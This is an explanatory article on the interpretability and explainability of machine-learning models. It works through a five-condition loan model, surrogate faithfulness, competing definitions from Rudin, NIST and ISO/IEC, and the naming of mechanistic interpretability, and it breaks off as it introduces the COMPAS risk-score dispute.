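# Interpretability and Explainability of Machine-Learning Models, and How Certain an Explanation Can Be

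## What a trained model is and what it means to explain it

Interpretability and explainability refer to the effort to understand how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Researchers and standards bodies disagree about how the two terms differ, but they agree on the object of study. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a loan application or a question, into an output, such as a decision, a score or a passage of text. A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary computer program line by line, whereas a learning procedure fits a model to data, and the resulting rules may be ones that nobody wrote or foresaw.

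### Features, parameters and training

The measurable properties that make up an input are its features. A loan applicant's income is one. The adjustable numbers inside the function, which determine how the features combine, are its parameters. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a small example. They predict the mathematics grades of Portuguese school students, on a scale from 0 to 20, from a single feature, the student's grade in Portuguese:

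predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

This model is simple enough to understand from its formula. The average Portuguese grade is 12.55, so the parameter 10.46 is the predicted mathematics grade for a student with that average, and 0.77 is how much the prediction rises with each extra point in Portuguese. For a student with 15 in Portuguese, the model predicts about 12.3 in mathematics.

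Training is the search for good parameter values. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose an architecture, which fixes the general shape of the function but leaves its parameters open. They collect examples labeled with the right answers and choose a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. An algorithm then starts from some initial parameter values and adjusts them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the average loss. The most common algorithms use gradient descent, which calculates the direction in which to change each parameter to reduce the loss. Finally, the researchers test the trained model on examples they kept out of the training data.

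A neural network is also a function produced by training, but it has many more parts. Its basic element, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a parameter called a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function that acts roughly as a threshold. The outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next. When Freiesleben and colleagues replaced their one-line formula with a three-layer network, the average squared error on unseen students fell from 16.0 to 8.9. The network also used all the other recorded facts about the students, so the improvement is not all due to the architecture. But the network was harder to interpret than the formula, because a large value for one weight might raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the rest of the network. Larger networks are no easier to interpret piece by piece. Freiesleben and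 colleagues reproduce an example from image recognition in which a single neuron responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

### Exact copies and exact reruns

Anyone can download the weights of some very large current networks. In November 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active in any one run (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). A person with the file and enough hardware can run the model, record every intermediate value and change any of those values partway through. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such access is unusual for a complicated system, and that nobody has it to a living brain.

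Such a computation can be repeated exactly, even though a chatbot often answers the same question differently. Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it uses those probabilities to draw one at random. Engineers can switch off the draw and always take the most probable token, but some variation remains. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces it to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and on a shared server the order depends on how many requests the machine is handling together. With the random draw off, the company's engineers gave one large model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses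 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the engineers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reached a similar result without changing the software. Repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as the type of chip, the software versions, the number format and the number of simultaneous requests stayed the same. The exceptions were a few routines in which parallel processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the specialised chips' rounding step by step on ordinary processors, and used it to predict every intermediate value of a small language model. In practice, someone who records the conditions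 of a run can therefore reproduce the whole computation.

### Where the difficulty lies

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes it as a paradox that researchers typically do not know how a network performs its task, even though they know its weights and architecture in full, observe its internal values without error and can repeat any experiment perfectly. Barez and colleagues point out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A complete record of the training would probably not explain how the network works either. Stein and Raidl argue that even designers with full access to the learning process may fail to understand it, because the course of training is sensitive to the starting weights and the data, and each adjustment affects the next.

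Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr to locate the gap between having a network's weights and understanding the network. The lowest level is the implementation, which for a network means the multiplications and additions and the hardware that carries them out. The next is the algorithm, which covers what the intermediate quantities represent and how the network gets from one to the next. The highest is the purpose of the computation and why the network's strategy suits that purpose. A copy of the weights provides the lowest level completely but not the other two, at least not in a form that a person can use.

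A printout of every multiplication behind one answer from a large network would be complete and correct, but no one could understand it. An explanation therefore has to be much shorter than the computation. It also has to be easier to understand, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares most explanation methods to statistics. An average reduces a large table of data to one number, and an explanation method reduces a large function to a few. People can misread either result even when the arithmetic is correct. Users of an explanation method have to establish separately whether its numbers are faithful to the function and whether they answer the intended question.

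The central puzzle of the subject is why explanations of a model are uncertain when anyone who holds its weights can inspect the whole computation. Chance inside the machine is an unlikely source, given the reruns above. So is lack of access, although outsiders who can reach a model only through a company's website do lack it. That leaves the step of reducing the full record to a short statement. Such a statement usually covers inputs that nobody has run, or picks out a few intermediate values as the ones that mattered, and it can be wrong in several ways.

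### A loan model with a known rule

Such statements are easier to check on a very small model. Suppose a lender's model uses five yes-or-no conditions: whether the applicant has a regular income, low debts, a year without missed payments, some savings, and at least two years at the same address. It approves anyone who meets at least three. In the terms above, it is a single neuron with a threshold of 3 and five features, each counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no and given a weight of 1. One applicant meets all five conditions, and the model approves her.

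Five yes-or-no answers can combine in 32 ways, and the model approves 16 of them. Anyone can list all 32 combinations with the model's decisions and check a proposed explanation against the list. This is rarely possible with a large network, because even a hundred yes-or-no features give more than 10³⁰ combinations, and for most networks nobody has a plain statement of the true rule to compare with.

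Researchers build artificial test cases for the same reason. *AttributionLab* (2023) designs both the data and the network by hand, because a network trained on designed data may get every example right by learning a different pattern from the one intended. It also acknowledges that tests on designed networks alone might be biased. The loan model has the same weakness. An explanation method that fails on it has a real fault, but success is weaker evidence that the method works on trained networks, which are seldom so tidy.

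Anyone explaining the approval must first decide exactly what to explain, which is called the explanandum. A local explanation accounts for a single output, for example "the model approved her because she met at least three of the five conditions". A global explanation describes the behaviour of the model as a whole, for example "it approves everyone who meets at least three conditions and refuses everyone else". These two explanations sound alike because the rule is so simple, but in a larger model a reason that fits one applicant may not apply to the next.

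An explanation is post hoc if it comes from analysing the model after training. An analyst might change the applicant's answers from yes to no, one at a time, rerun the model and report that it still approves the application after each change. The report would be correct, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that none of the conditions matters, because the model refuses applicants who meet none of them. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, classify most explanation methods as post hoc. These methods do not change the model, but their explanations may not reflect the actual basis for its decisions.

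A common post hoc technique is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the complex one and that people read in its place. For the lender, a surrogate might ignore savings and address and approve anyone who meets at least two of the other three conditions. It makes the same decision as the real model for 26 of the 32 possible combinations of answers, including those of the applicant above. But it approves a person who has only a regular income and low debts, whom the real model refuses. It also refuses someone who has an income, savings and a settled address but fails on debts and payments, whom the real model approves.

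Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does, and by that standard the surrogate fails on six combinations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs, while explanatory faithfulness also requires that they reach those outputs by the same steps. For example, one program could count the yes answers and approve if there are at least three. Another could go through all ten possible trios of conditions and approve if it finds one with three yeses. The programs agree on every applicant, so a description of the first is behaviourally faithful to the second but wrong about how it works. Explanatory faithfulness assumes that the network contains a definite procedure for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend that assumption at length,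 but it is easier to accept for a ten-line program than for a network with trillions of weights.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

All of these terms concern the model, and questions about a model are easily confused with questions about the people or things it describes. The lender's rule gives two years at the same address as much weight as a year without missed payments, but inspecting the rule cannot show whether people who stay at one address are more likely to repay. An applicant who moves money into savings the week before applying may turn a refusal into an approval without becoming more likely to repay.

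Freiesleben and colleagues call the first kind of inquiry model audit and the second scientific inference, and criticise current methods for often conflating them. The one-line grades formula allows a fairly direct inference about the world. Its slope is 0.77, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91, and if the model's assumptions hold, this supports a conclusion about how closely students' language and mathematics grades go together. A weight in the middle of Freiesleben and colleagues' neural network supports no such conclusion, because it does not correspond to anything in the students' lives. They think researchers can still learn about the world from the network as a whole if they choose methods suited to the purpose.

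The difference can change an explanation's content. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict death within five years from a person's age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, and deliberately left out body mass index. They calculated attribution scores, which measure how much each feature contributed to an output, in two ways. The first method breaks the statistical links between features before scoring them. It gave body mass index a score of zero, which seems right for a feature the model doesn't use. The second method keeps those links, and it gave body mass index a nonzero score because body mass index is correlated with features the model does use.

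Chen and colleagues do not call either version an error. They argue that when a bank refuses an applicant, the thing to explain is the bank's particular model, and they tested this on records from an online lending site. They set up to ten of each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values and measured the change in the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much further when the scores came from the version that breaks the links. This result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because for a simple additive model like theirs, that version necessarily picks the features whose change moves the output most. In a second experiment, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Here the version that keeps the links found more of the 40. The trained model had tended to select a few genes from each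 correlated group and drop the rest, which does not hurt prediction but is a problem for a biologist who wants to know which genes to study.

Neither version by itself shows what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, warns that most such methods measure association relative to a chosen set of reference inputs. Their scores can be interpreted causally only under assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state and which hold even less often.

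Both questions can matter to a lender. Age is not among the five conditions, so a faithful explanation of the model gives age no role in any decision. But older applicants may be more likely to have savings and a settled address, and if so, the model will approve them more often. An official looking for discrimination would want to know that. Chen and colleagues suggest that scores that preserve the links between features can help expose such a dependence, though they add that a simple check for correlation would also do so.

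## How engineers and standards bodies define the two words

Many engineers would call the lender's five-condition model interpretable, because anyone can read its rule. They would call a large neural network at most explainable, and only if a separate method could account for its decisions afterwards. Official documents draw the distinction differently and disagree with one another. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of earlier surveys, found no agreement on what either word means.

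The definitions differ on whether understanding comes from the model's own structure or from later analysis, whether it concerns the mechanism or the meaning of the output, and whether it covers the whole model or a single result.

### Built in or added afterwards

Later authors often repeat a definition from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Starting from a dictionary entry for "interpret", they defined interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". This definition cannot distinguish the two words because it uses one to define the other, and they left "explanation" without a formal definition. Their account also does not depend on whether the understanding is built into the model. They wanted tests of an explanation's quality to work equally well for a readable model and for a later analysis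 of a black box (a model whose workings people cannot follow).

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the two words by the quality of an explanation rather than its origin. They define the goal of interpretability as describing a system's internals in a way people can understand. A complete description must be accurate, and it is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. An explainable model needs both interpretability and completeness, so a model can be interpretable without being explainable. By these standards, a full printout of a network's operations is complete but not interpretable, because there are too many operations for people to follow. ResNet, a popular design for classifying images, performs about 10 billion on a single image.

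*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the clearest account of the common engineering distinction. An interpretable model is "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. For example, a lender might require that predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise. Explainable machine learning keeps the black box and then builds a second model to explain it. Rudin recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions because the second model cannot be completely faithful to the first.

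This nearly reverses the ranking in Gilpin and colleagues' paper, which treats explainability as a higher achievement that an interpretable system may lack. Rudin considers explainability a poor substitute for interpretability. She also thinks interpretability can have no all-purpose definition, because what makes a model understandable depends on the field. A short list of rules may suit a parole decision, but it is much harder to say what would count as an interpretable model of photographs.

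### Mechanism or meaning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the two words differently, drawing on experimental psychology. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, Broniatowski (2021) argues that people form two mental representations of a model's output. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced the output, usually in technical detail. An interpretation gives the output's meaning in context, so that a person can make a decision.

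Broniatowski's example is the "check engine" light in a car. The explanation might be that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow. The driver's interpretation is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. A mechanic can use the explanation to find the fault, but most drivers only need the interpretation.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, uses this division. It defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the "meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". According to the chapter, transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how the system reached a decision, and interpretability can show why it did so and what the decision means to the user. NIST is now revising the framework.

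Mechanism and meaning are distinct. The lender's rule fully describes the mechanism, but it does not tell a loan officer whether "approved" means that an applicant is likely to repay. The boundary between "how" and "why" is less clear. NIST suggests improving interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction, but most other authors would call such a description an explanation.

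### The whole model or a single result

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define both words in a joint technical report on testing AI systems, TR 29119-11 (ISO/IEC, 2020). Interpretability is the "level of understanding how the underlying (AI) technology works", and explainability is the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result". Interpretability therefore concerns the technology in general, while explainability concerns a particular result, much like the difference between a global and a local explanation.

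These definitions only partly match NIST's. Understanding how a network works in general is interpretability for ISO/IEC but explainability for NIST. Understanding how it reached one decision is explainability for both. The 2020 report has no equivalent of what NIST calls interpretability, which is the meaning of the output for its user.

Some practitioners make the same distinction as that report. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people with experience of explaining models that process text, between December 2023 and September 2024. They had contacted 94 experts, found through earlier research, referrals and online searches. The participants received the questions in advance, including a request to define the two words and say how they differ.

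Ten of the 15 said that interpretability means understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any specific output. Ten also said that explainability means explaining a model's outputs and decisions. Yet seven agreed that the words can be used interchangeably. At least two of those seven must also have given the first definition, so some people evidently accept the words as synonyms while still seeing a difference between them.

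The study is evidence that this usage exists, but it cannot show how common it is. Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample, and all the participants work with text. The researchers sorted free-form answers into themes, and another team might have sorted them differently. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about who took part. Its list of participants has ten people from industry and five from universities, but the figures in its discussion of limitations are nine and six.

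Other authors use "interpretability" to describe single decisions. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, reports that Miller defined it as how well a person could understand a model's decision in a given context. Miller's definition would fit explainability as the 2020 ISO/IEC report defines it.

### Explainability as an umbrella term

In September 2025, ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on the subject. In its introduction, ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts explainability as the umbrella term. A system is explainable if it "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". ISO/IEC notes that some people call this concept interpretability and use explainability for something else. It does not adopt their usage, because the specification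 is meant to help organisations comply with regulations whichever word those regulations use.

A different subcommittee had written the 2020 report on testing, so ISO/IEC now has one document that distinguishes between the two words and another that largely treats them as the same.

The 2025 specification merges the two words only partly, because it keeps "interpretability" for one narrower property. A model has intrinsic interpretability if it "holds its criteria and decision process" in an intelligible form, which is close to Rudin's idea of an interpretable model. Access to the model is not enough, and according to a note in the specification, a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify. The specification also separates two things that people call a black box. A closed box is one from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs, while an opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability.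 A very large network whose weights anyone can download is opaque but not closed. If the lender kept its model's five conditions secret, the model would be closed but not opaque.

ISO/IEC also distinguishes an explanation from an interpretation. An explanation is the result of expressing reasons in a way that people can understand, such as a sentence or a chart. An interpretation is the result of a person understanding those reasons, either through an explanation or directly, for example by reading the lender's rule.

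The specification's most useful distinction is between a rationale and a justification for a decision. A rationale identifies one or more causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification is information "sufficient to choose a given decision among the possible outcomes", with no assumption about which causes affected the process.

In the loan model, a justification is not always a rationale. Suppose the lender uses the program that searches the ten trios of conditions, starting with income, debts and missed payments and stopping at the first trio with three yeses. The applicant who meets all five conditions passes on the first trio, so "She has a regular income, low debts and no missed payments" is both a rationale and a justification. "She has low debts, some savings and a settled address" is also a justification, since anyone who meets those three conditions is approved,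 but it is not a rationale, because the program stopped before it reached that trio. Each of the other eight trios also gives a justification that is not a rationale.

A justification and a rationale also need different evidence. To check a justification that names three conditions, an analyst can run the model on the four possible applicants who meet them and see whether it approves them all. Those runs would give the same results whether the program counts yeses or searches through trios, so checking a rationale requires evidence about the program's internal steps.

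Because an explanation may express either kind of reason, a system can meet the 2025 definition of explainability without anyone learning what caused its output. That may be acceptable for an applicant who wants to know what would be enough for approval. ISO/IEC allows explanations for end users to prioritize comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. But it also lists "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons" as a purpose of explainability, and a justification cannot ensure that.

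### Four objects under the definitions

Four examples help show the practical effect of these disagreements. The first is a small decision tree that sorts loan applicants by asking a few yes-or-no questions. The second is a chart of attribution scores for one applicant, calculated from a complex model. The third is a circuit, a part of a neural network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a particular behaviour. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a language model that is given "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some of its components locate an earlier "A", and others retrieve the letter that followed it. The fourth example is the car's warning light.

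The sources discuss only some of these cases, and the other entries follow from their wording.

| Definition | Small decision tree | Chart of attribution scores | Circuit in a language model | Warning light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretable | Interpretable if its user understands it | Interpretable to specialists | Doubtful: clear, but gives no reason |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Interpretable and complete, so explainable | Interpretable but incomplete | Interpretable to specialists; complete for one behaviour at most | Neither |
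| Rudin | Interpretable | Explainable | Explainable | Neither |
| ISO/IEC, 2020 | Both | Explainability | Mainly interpretability | Neither |
| Broniatowski, 2021 | Explanation | Partial explanation | Explanation | Interpretation |
| NIST, 2023 | Explainability | Either, since it partly answers both "how" and "why" | Explainability | Interpretability |
| ISO/IEC, 2025 | Explainability, through intrinsic interpretability | Explainability, post hoc | Explainability, post hoc | Neither |

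The decision tree meets most of the definitions, though it would count as explainable under NIST's and interpretable under Rudin's. The warning light is a clear example of interpretability under NIST's definition but barely qualifies under the others. The circuit is the hardest to classify, because the people who study circuits call their field interpretability, but their work would count as explainability under Rudin's definition.

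### Why research on circuits has the name interpretability

Researchers look for circuits after training, in networks that nobody designed to be readable, so the resulting account is post hoc. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the field's name, mechanistic interpretability, which first appeared publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers between March 2020 and April 2021. The name dates from a time when machine learning mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's output.

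In that field, "interpretability" already meant the analysis of trained networks. Olah added "mechanistic" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which faced growing scepticism. Both are post hoc methods, and the distinction did not concern models that people can read directly.

Language-processing researchers had separately arrived at a similar usage. They had been analysing trained networks since at least 2016, and in 2020 their main conference introduced a track called "Interpretability and Analysis". When circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, two communities were doing similar work under the same name. Some established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods.

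Saphra and Wiegreffe find that "mechanistic interpretability" now has four meanings. The strictest is research that identifies the causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one is any research that describes a network's internals. Some people use the term for whatever a particular community produces, and others for all research on interpreting AI models. One popular guide drew the boundary oddly, counting activation patching (replacing an internal value during a run to see what changes) as mechanistic but not the paper that the guide's author credited with the technique.

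Saphra and Wiegreffe report that established language researchers increasingly embrace the label "mechanistic", but a more recent survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), finds that academics have not broadly adopted it.

### Using the words interchangeably

There is a good case for treating "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, as many researchers already do. Anyone who distinguishes between them cannot expect readers to draw the same distinction. A hospital that orders an "interpretable" system might receive a short list of rules from a supplier who follows Rudin, or a well-designed warning light from one who follows NIST. Dhaini and colleagues reported their participants' divided views, then used "explainability" for both concepts in the rest of their paper.

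New definitions seem unlikely to settle what the two words mean. *Explainable AI (XAI)* proposes that explainability provides insights to a particular audience to meet a need, while interpretability is how well those insights make sense given what the audience knows. The paper describes this distinction as not ideal. Its definition makes interpretability a property of the insights rather than of the model, which differs from Rudin's usage.

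The main argument against using the two words interchangeably is that it can hide an important difference. A company could attach a chart of scores to a black box and advertise the result as interpretable, and a buyer might believe the model itself was readable. But a buyer can guard against this by asking for the specific property, such as intrinsic interpretability or a rationale for each decision. The phrase "interpretable model" is also fairly safe to rely on outside NIST's documents, since it usually refers to a model whose own structure people can follow.

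### Krishnan's case against seeking a definition

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. This makes them hard to use in solving the problems that led people to call for interpretability. It also undermines attempts to define interpretability by a technical feature, such as a small number of rules, because nobody can check whether the feature captures the concept without an adequate account of the concept itself.

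Krishnan also argues that interpretability is often only a means to an end, such as avoiding discrimination, and that there may be better means. In her view, people who start by demanding interpretability have mistaken one possible solution for the problem. She recommends discussing the ends directly wherever possible. In the lender's case, an official worried about age discrimination could compare approval rates for older and younger applicants without seeing the rule.

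The forum post *EIS II* uses a parable to make a similar point to engineers. One engineer tries to repair an image classifier using an imperfect hypothesis about the network's inner workings, and the repaired network labels many gorillas as humans. Another engineer, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and notices that it includes very few Black people. Retraining the network on more representative data mostly solves the problem.

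One reply to the argument about meaning is that people can test for understanding without first agreeing on a definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe one experiment in which people receive an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output, and another in which they have to say what change to the input would produce a different output. Such tests don't capture everything people mean by interpretability, but they have right and wrong answers, which makes them safer than asking people which of two explanations they prefer. Gilpin and colleagues repeat a warning that human judgements favour simple descriptions, which can lead researchers to build systems that are persuasive rather than transparent.

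The argument about ends is stronger, and Doshi-Velez and Kim accept part of it. They agree that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have tested the system thoroughly in real use. Their examples include sorting mail by postal code. But they argue that explanations are useful when nobody can fully state what the system should achieve. The official who compares approval rates by age will find a bias against older people, but will miss a bias that nobody thought to check for. Similarly, engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A readable account of the model may reveal a problem nobody listed, although a misleading account may conceal it.

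Sometimes an explanation is an end in itself. Broniatowski quotes a US credit regulation that requires lenders to give refused applicants an accurate description of "the factors actually considered or scored". Comparing approval rates would not satisfy that requirement, even if the rates were fair. Krishnan's advice to discuss the ends directly still helps, because the words "actually considered" suggest that the lender owes the applicant a rationale, not just a justification.

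## Models that can be read directly and explanations added afterwards

When a refused applicant asks what a lender "actually considered", someone can read the answer directly from the model if it is simple enough. Otherwise, an analyst has to study the trained model and write a separate account of it. Engineers usually mean this difference when they contrast interpretable models with explainable ones.

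### Three kinds of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates three properties that people conflate when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each feature, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning of its own. The training procedure is algorithmically transparent if researchers understand it well enough to say how it will behave on new data, for instance by proving that it always reaches one best solution.

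A short rule list does well on all three. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, trained one to predict whether a defendant in Florida would face a new charge within two years:

- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes;
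- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes;
- otherwise, predict no.

Anyone can apply this list in seconds, and each condition makes sense alone. The list is also algorithmically transparent because of how the program CORELS found it. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest score, which is the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.005, an extra rule has to correct at least 0.5 per cent of the training cases, or about 31 people out of 6,217. For each unfinished list, the program calculates a limit on how good any completed version could be. If it already has a finished list that beats the limit, it discards the unfinished one and every list that could be built from it. When no lists are left to examine, the best one found is certain to be the best of its kind. An older program that adds conditions one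 at a time might produce the same four lines, but nobody could say how close they were to the best possible list.

A decision tree with thousands of nodes is easier to understand in some ways than in others. Suppose a balanced tree has 2,047 questions and 2,048 end points. No one could keep the whole tree in mind, but each prediction requires only 11 questions. For this reason, Lipton suggests that simulatability may need two versions, one for the size of the whole model and one for the work needed to make a single prediction. The tree is decomposable because each question can be simple, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150. The result of training is harder to predict. Rudin discusses the common complaint that a small change in the training data can produce a completely different tree.

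A linear model with 5,000 correlated features is the easiest of the three to misread. It only multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, but at ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 14 hours to check one prediction. The weights look as meaningful as the 0.77 in the grades formula, but correlation makes them hard to interpret. If two features always have the same value, weights of 2 and 0 give the same outputs as weights of 1 and 1, or 5 and −3, so a reader might conclude that the second feature is irrelevant, helpful or harmful, depending on which weights the model has. In Lipton's example, the weight that connects vaccination with flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Linear models are strongest on algorithmic transparency, because researchers can prove that training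 converges to a unique solution. That proof fails when one feature exactly duplicates another, unless the training procedure includes a way to choose between tied solutions.

Later authors have changed the meaning of the third term, algorithmic transparency. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as understanding the procedure a model uses to produce its output. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, finds the stored case most similar to the new one and copies its label. A claim that a model is algorithmically transparent may therefore refer to how it learned or how it runs.

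### Why the type of model is not enough

Lipton concludes that no linear model, rule list or tree is interpretable merely because of its type, since a large one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The lender's five-condition model is technically a neural network with one neuron, and it is far easier to read than the tree with 2,047 questions. Simple models may also need complicated inputs. In one case Lipton reports, linear models could approach the accuracy of neural networks only by using heavily engineered features, which meant the models were no longer decomposable.

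Additive models are a popular compromise. An additive model has a curve for each feature that gives the amount each value adds to the prediction, and it sums these amounts. Some versions also have surfaces for selected pairs of features. People often call these glass-box models because anyone can plot every curve and surface. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the surfaces learned by standard methods are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against their knowledge of the subject. Koike's version forces every surface into the shape of a single lopsided hill. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and only slightly less accurate than those with unrestricted surfaces.

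Researchers who compare many models at once tend to classify them by type. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) list decision trees as simulatable and additive models as decomposable, whatever their size. They acknowledge that nobody can compare interpretability objectively across such different models, so they use measures such as the number of nodes in a tree instead.

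### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin's recommendation to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions rests largely on a short argument about the alternative. By an explanation she means a surrogate. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. The black box is too complicated for people to follow.
2. An explanation has to be something people can follow.
3. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box.
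4. People could then follow the black box after all, which contradicts the first step.

It follows that explanations "must be wrong", as Rudin puts it, in the sense that each one misrepresents the model for some inputs.

She illustrates the problem with a surrogate that agrees with the original model 90 per cent of the time. It would misstate the decision for 100 of 1,000 loan applicants. An analyst who has both models can find those 100 by comparing outputs, but they may be the people who most need an explanation. If the original model refuses exactly 100 of the 1,000, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 90 per cent of the time but is wrong about every refusal.

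Agreement on the other 900 does not show that the surrogate uses the same rule as the real model. The surrogate approves anyone with at least two of three things: a regular income, low debts and a year without missed payments. Both the surrogate and the real model approve an applicant who has a regular income, low debts and some savings but fails the other two conditions. Her income and low debts are enough under the surrogate's rule, but the real model would refuse her without the savings.

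### Testing the premises

The third step is the weakest because it equates a function with the procedure for calculating it. The program that searches through ten trios of conditions computes the same function as a much shorter rule, "approve anyone who meets at least three", since both give the same decision for all 32 possible applicants. A network with millions of weights might also compute something that people can state briefly.

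Rudin anticipates this, saying that if a complete explanation exists, nobody needs the original model. That is good practical advice, since the lender could discard the network and use the short rule. But it changes the conclusion, because post hoc analysis would then have produced an explanation that was right about every input and led to the better model. The analyst would still need to prove that the rule and the network always agree, which is rarely possible by trying every input. Theorems about the shortest exact description of a function bear on how often such rules exist for large networks.

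The argument also assumes that an explanation makes a claim about every input. A surrogate does, because it gives an output for each one, but many explanations claim less. For example, "Low debts, some savings and a settled address are enough for approval" is true even though it leaves out the nine other sets of three conditions that would also be enough.

Rudin gives a similar example in an appendix. A model might refuse a loan if the applicant has at least four bad past trades, or has a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades, or meets any of several hundred other conditions. Nobody could understand the whole model, but a refused applicant needs to see only the condition that applied to her.

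Rudin would probably reply that the form of this model guarantees the short reason, while a black box offers no such guarantee. She could add that an incomplete explanation may be useless even when it is true. Her example is two saliency maps of one photograph, one showing the evidence that it contains a husky and the other the evidence that it contains a flute. The maps look almost the same, so they show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. She proposes calling such outputs "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations, much as Bordt and colleagues compare them to averages. She thereby accepts that a partial account can be true and useful, but not that it reveals how the model reached a decision.

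Her argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than "must be wrong". A surrogate that computes a simpler function than the original is wrong about some inputs, and a partial account needs separate evidence that it is true and that its omissions do no harm. Anyone who keeps the black box also has two models to troubleshoot. These drawbacks are justified only if the black box does something that a readable model cannot.

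### The COMPAS case

COMPAS, a tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is the subject of the best-known dispute over a model that outsiders could not read. It scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using 137 questionnaire variables and a formula that its developer, Northpointe, keeps secret. The news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. After adjusting for criminal history, later offending, age and gender, it reported that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to be predicted to commit a future crime, and 77 per cent more likely to get a higher risk score for violent crime. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

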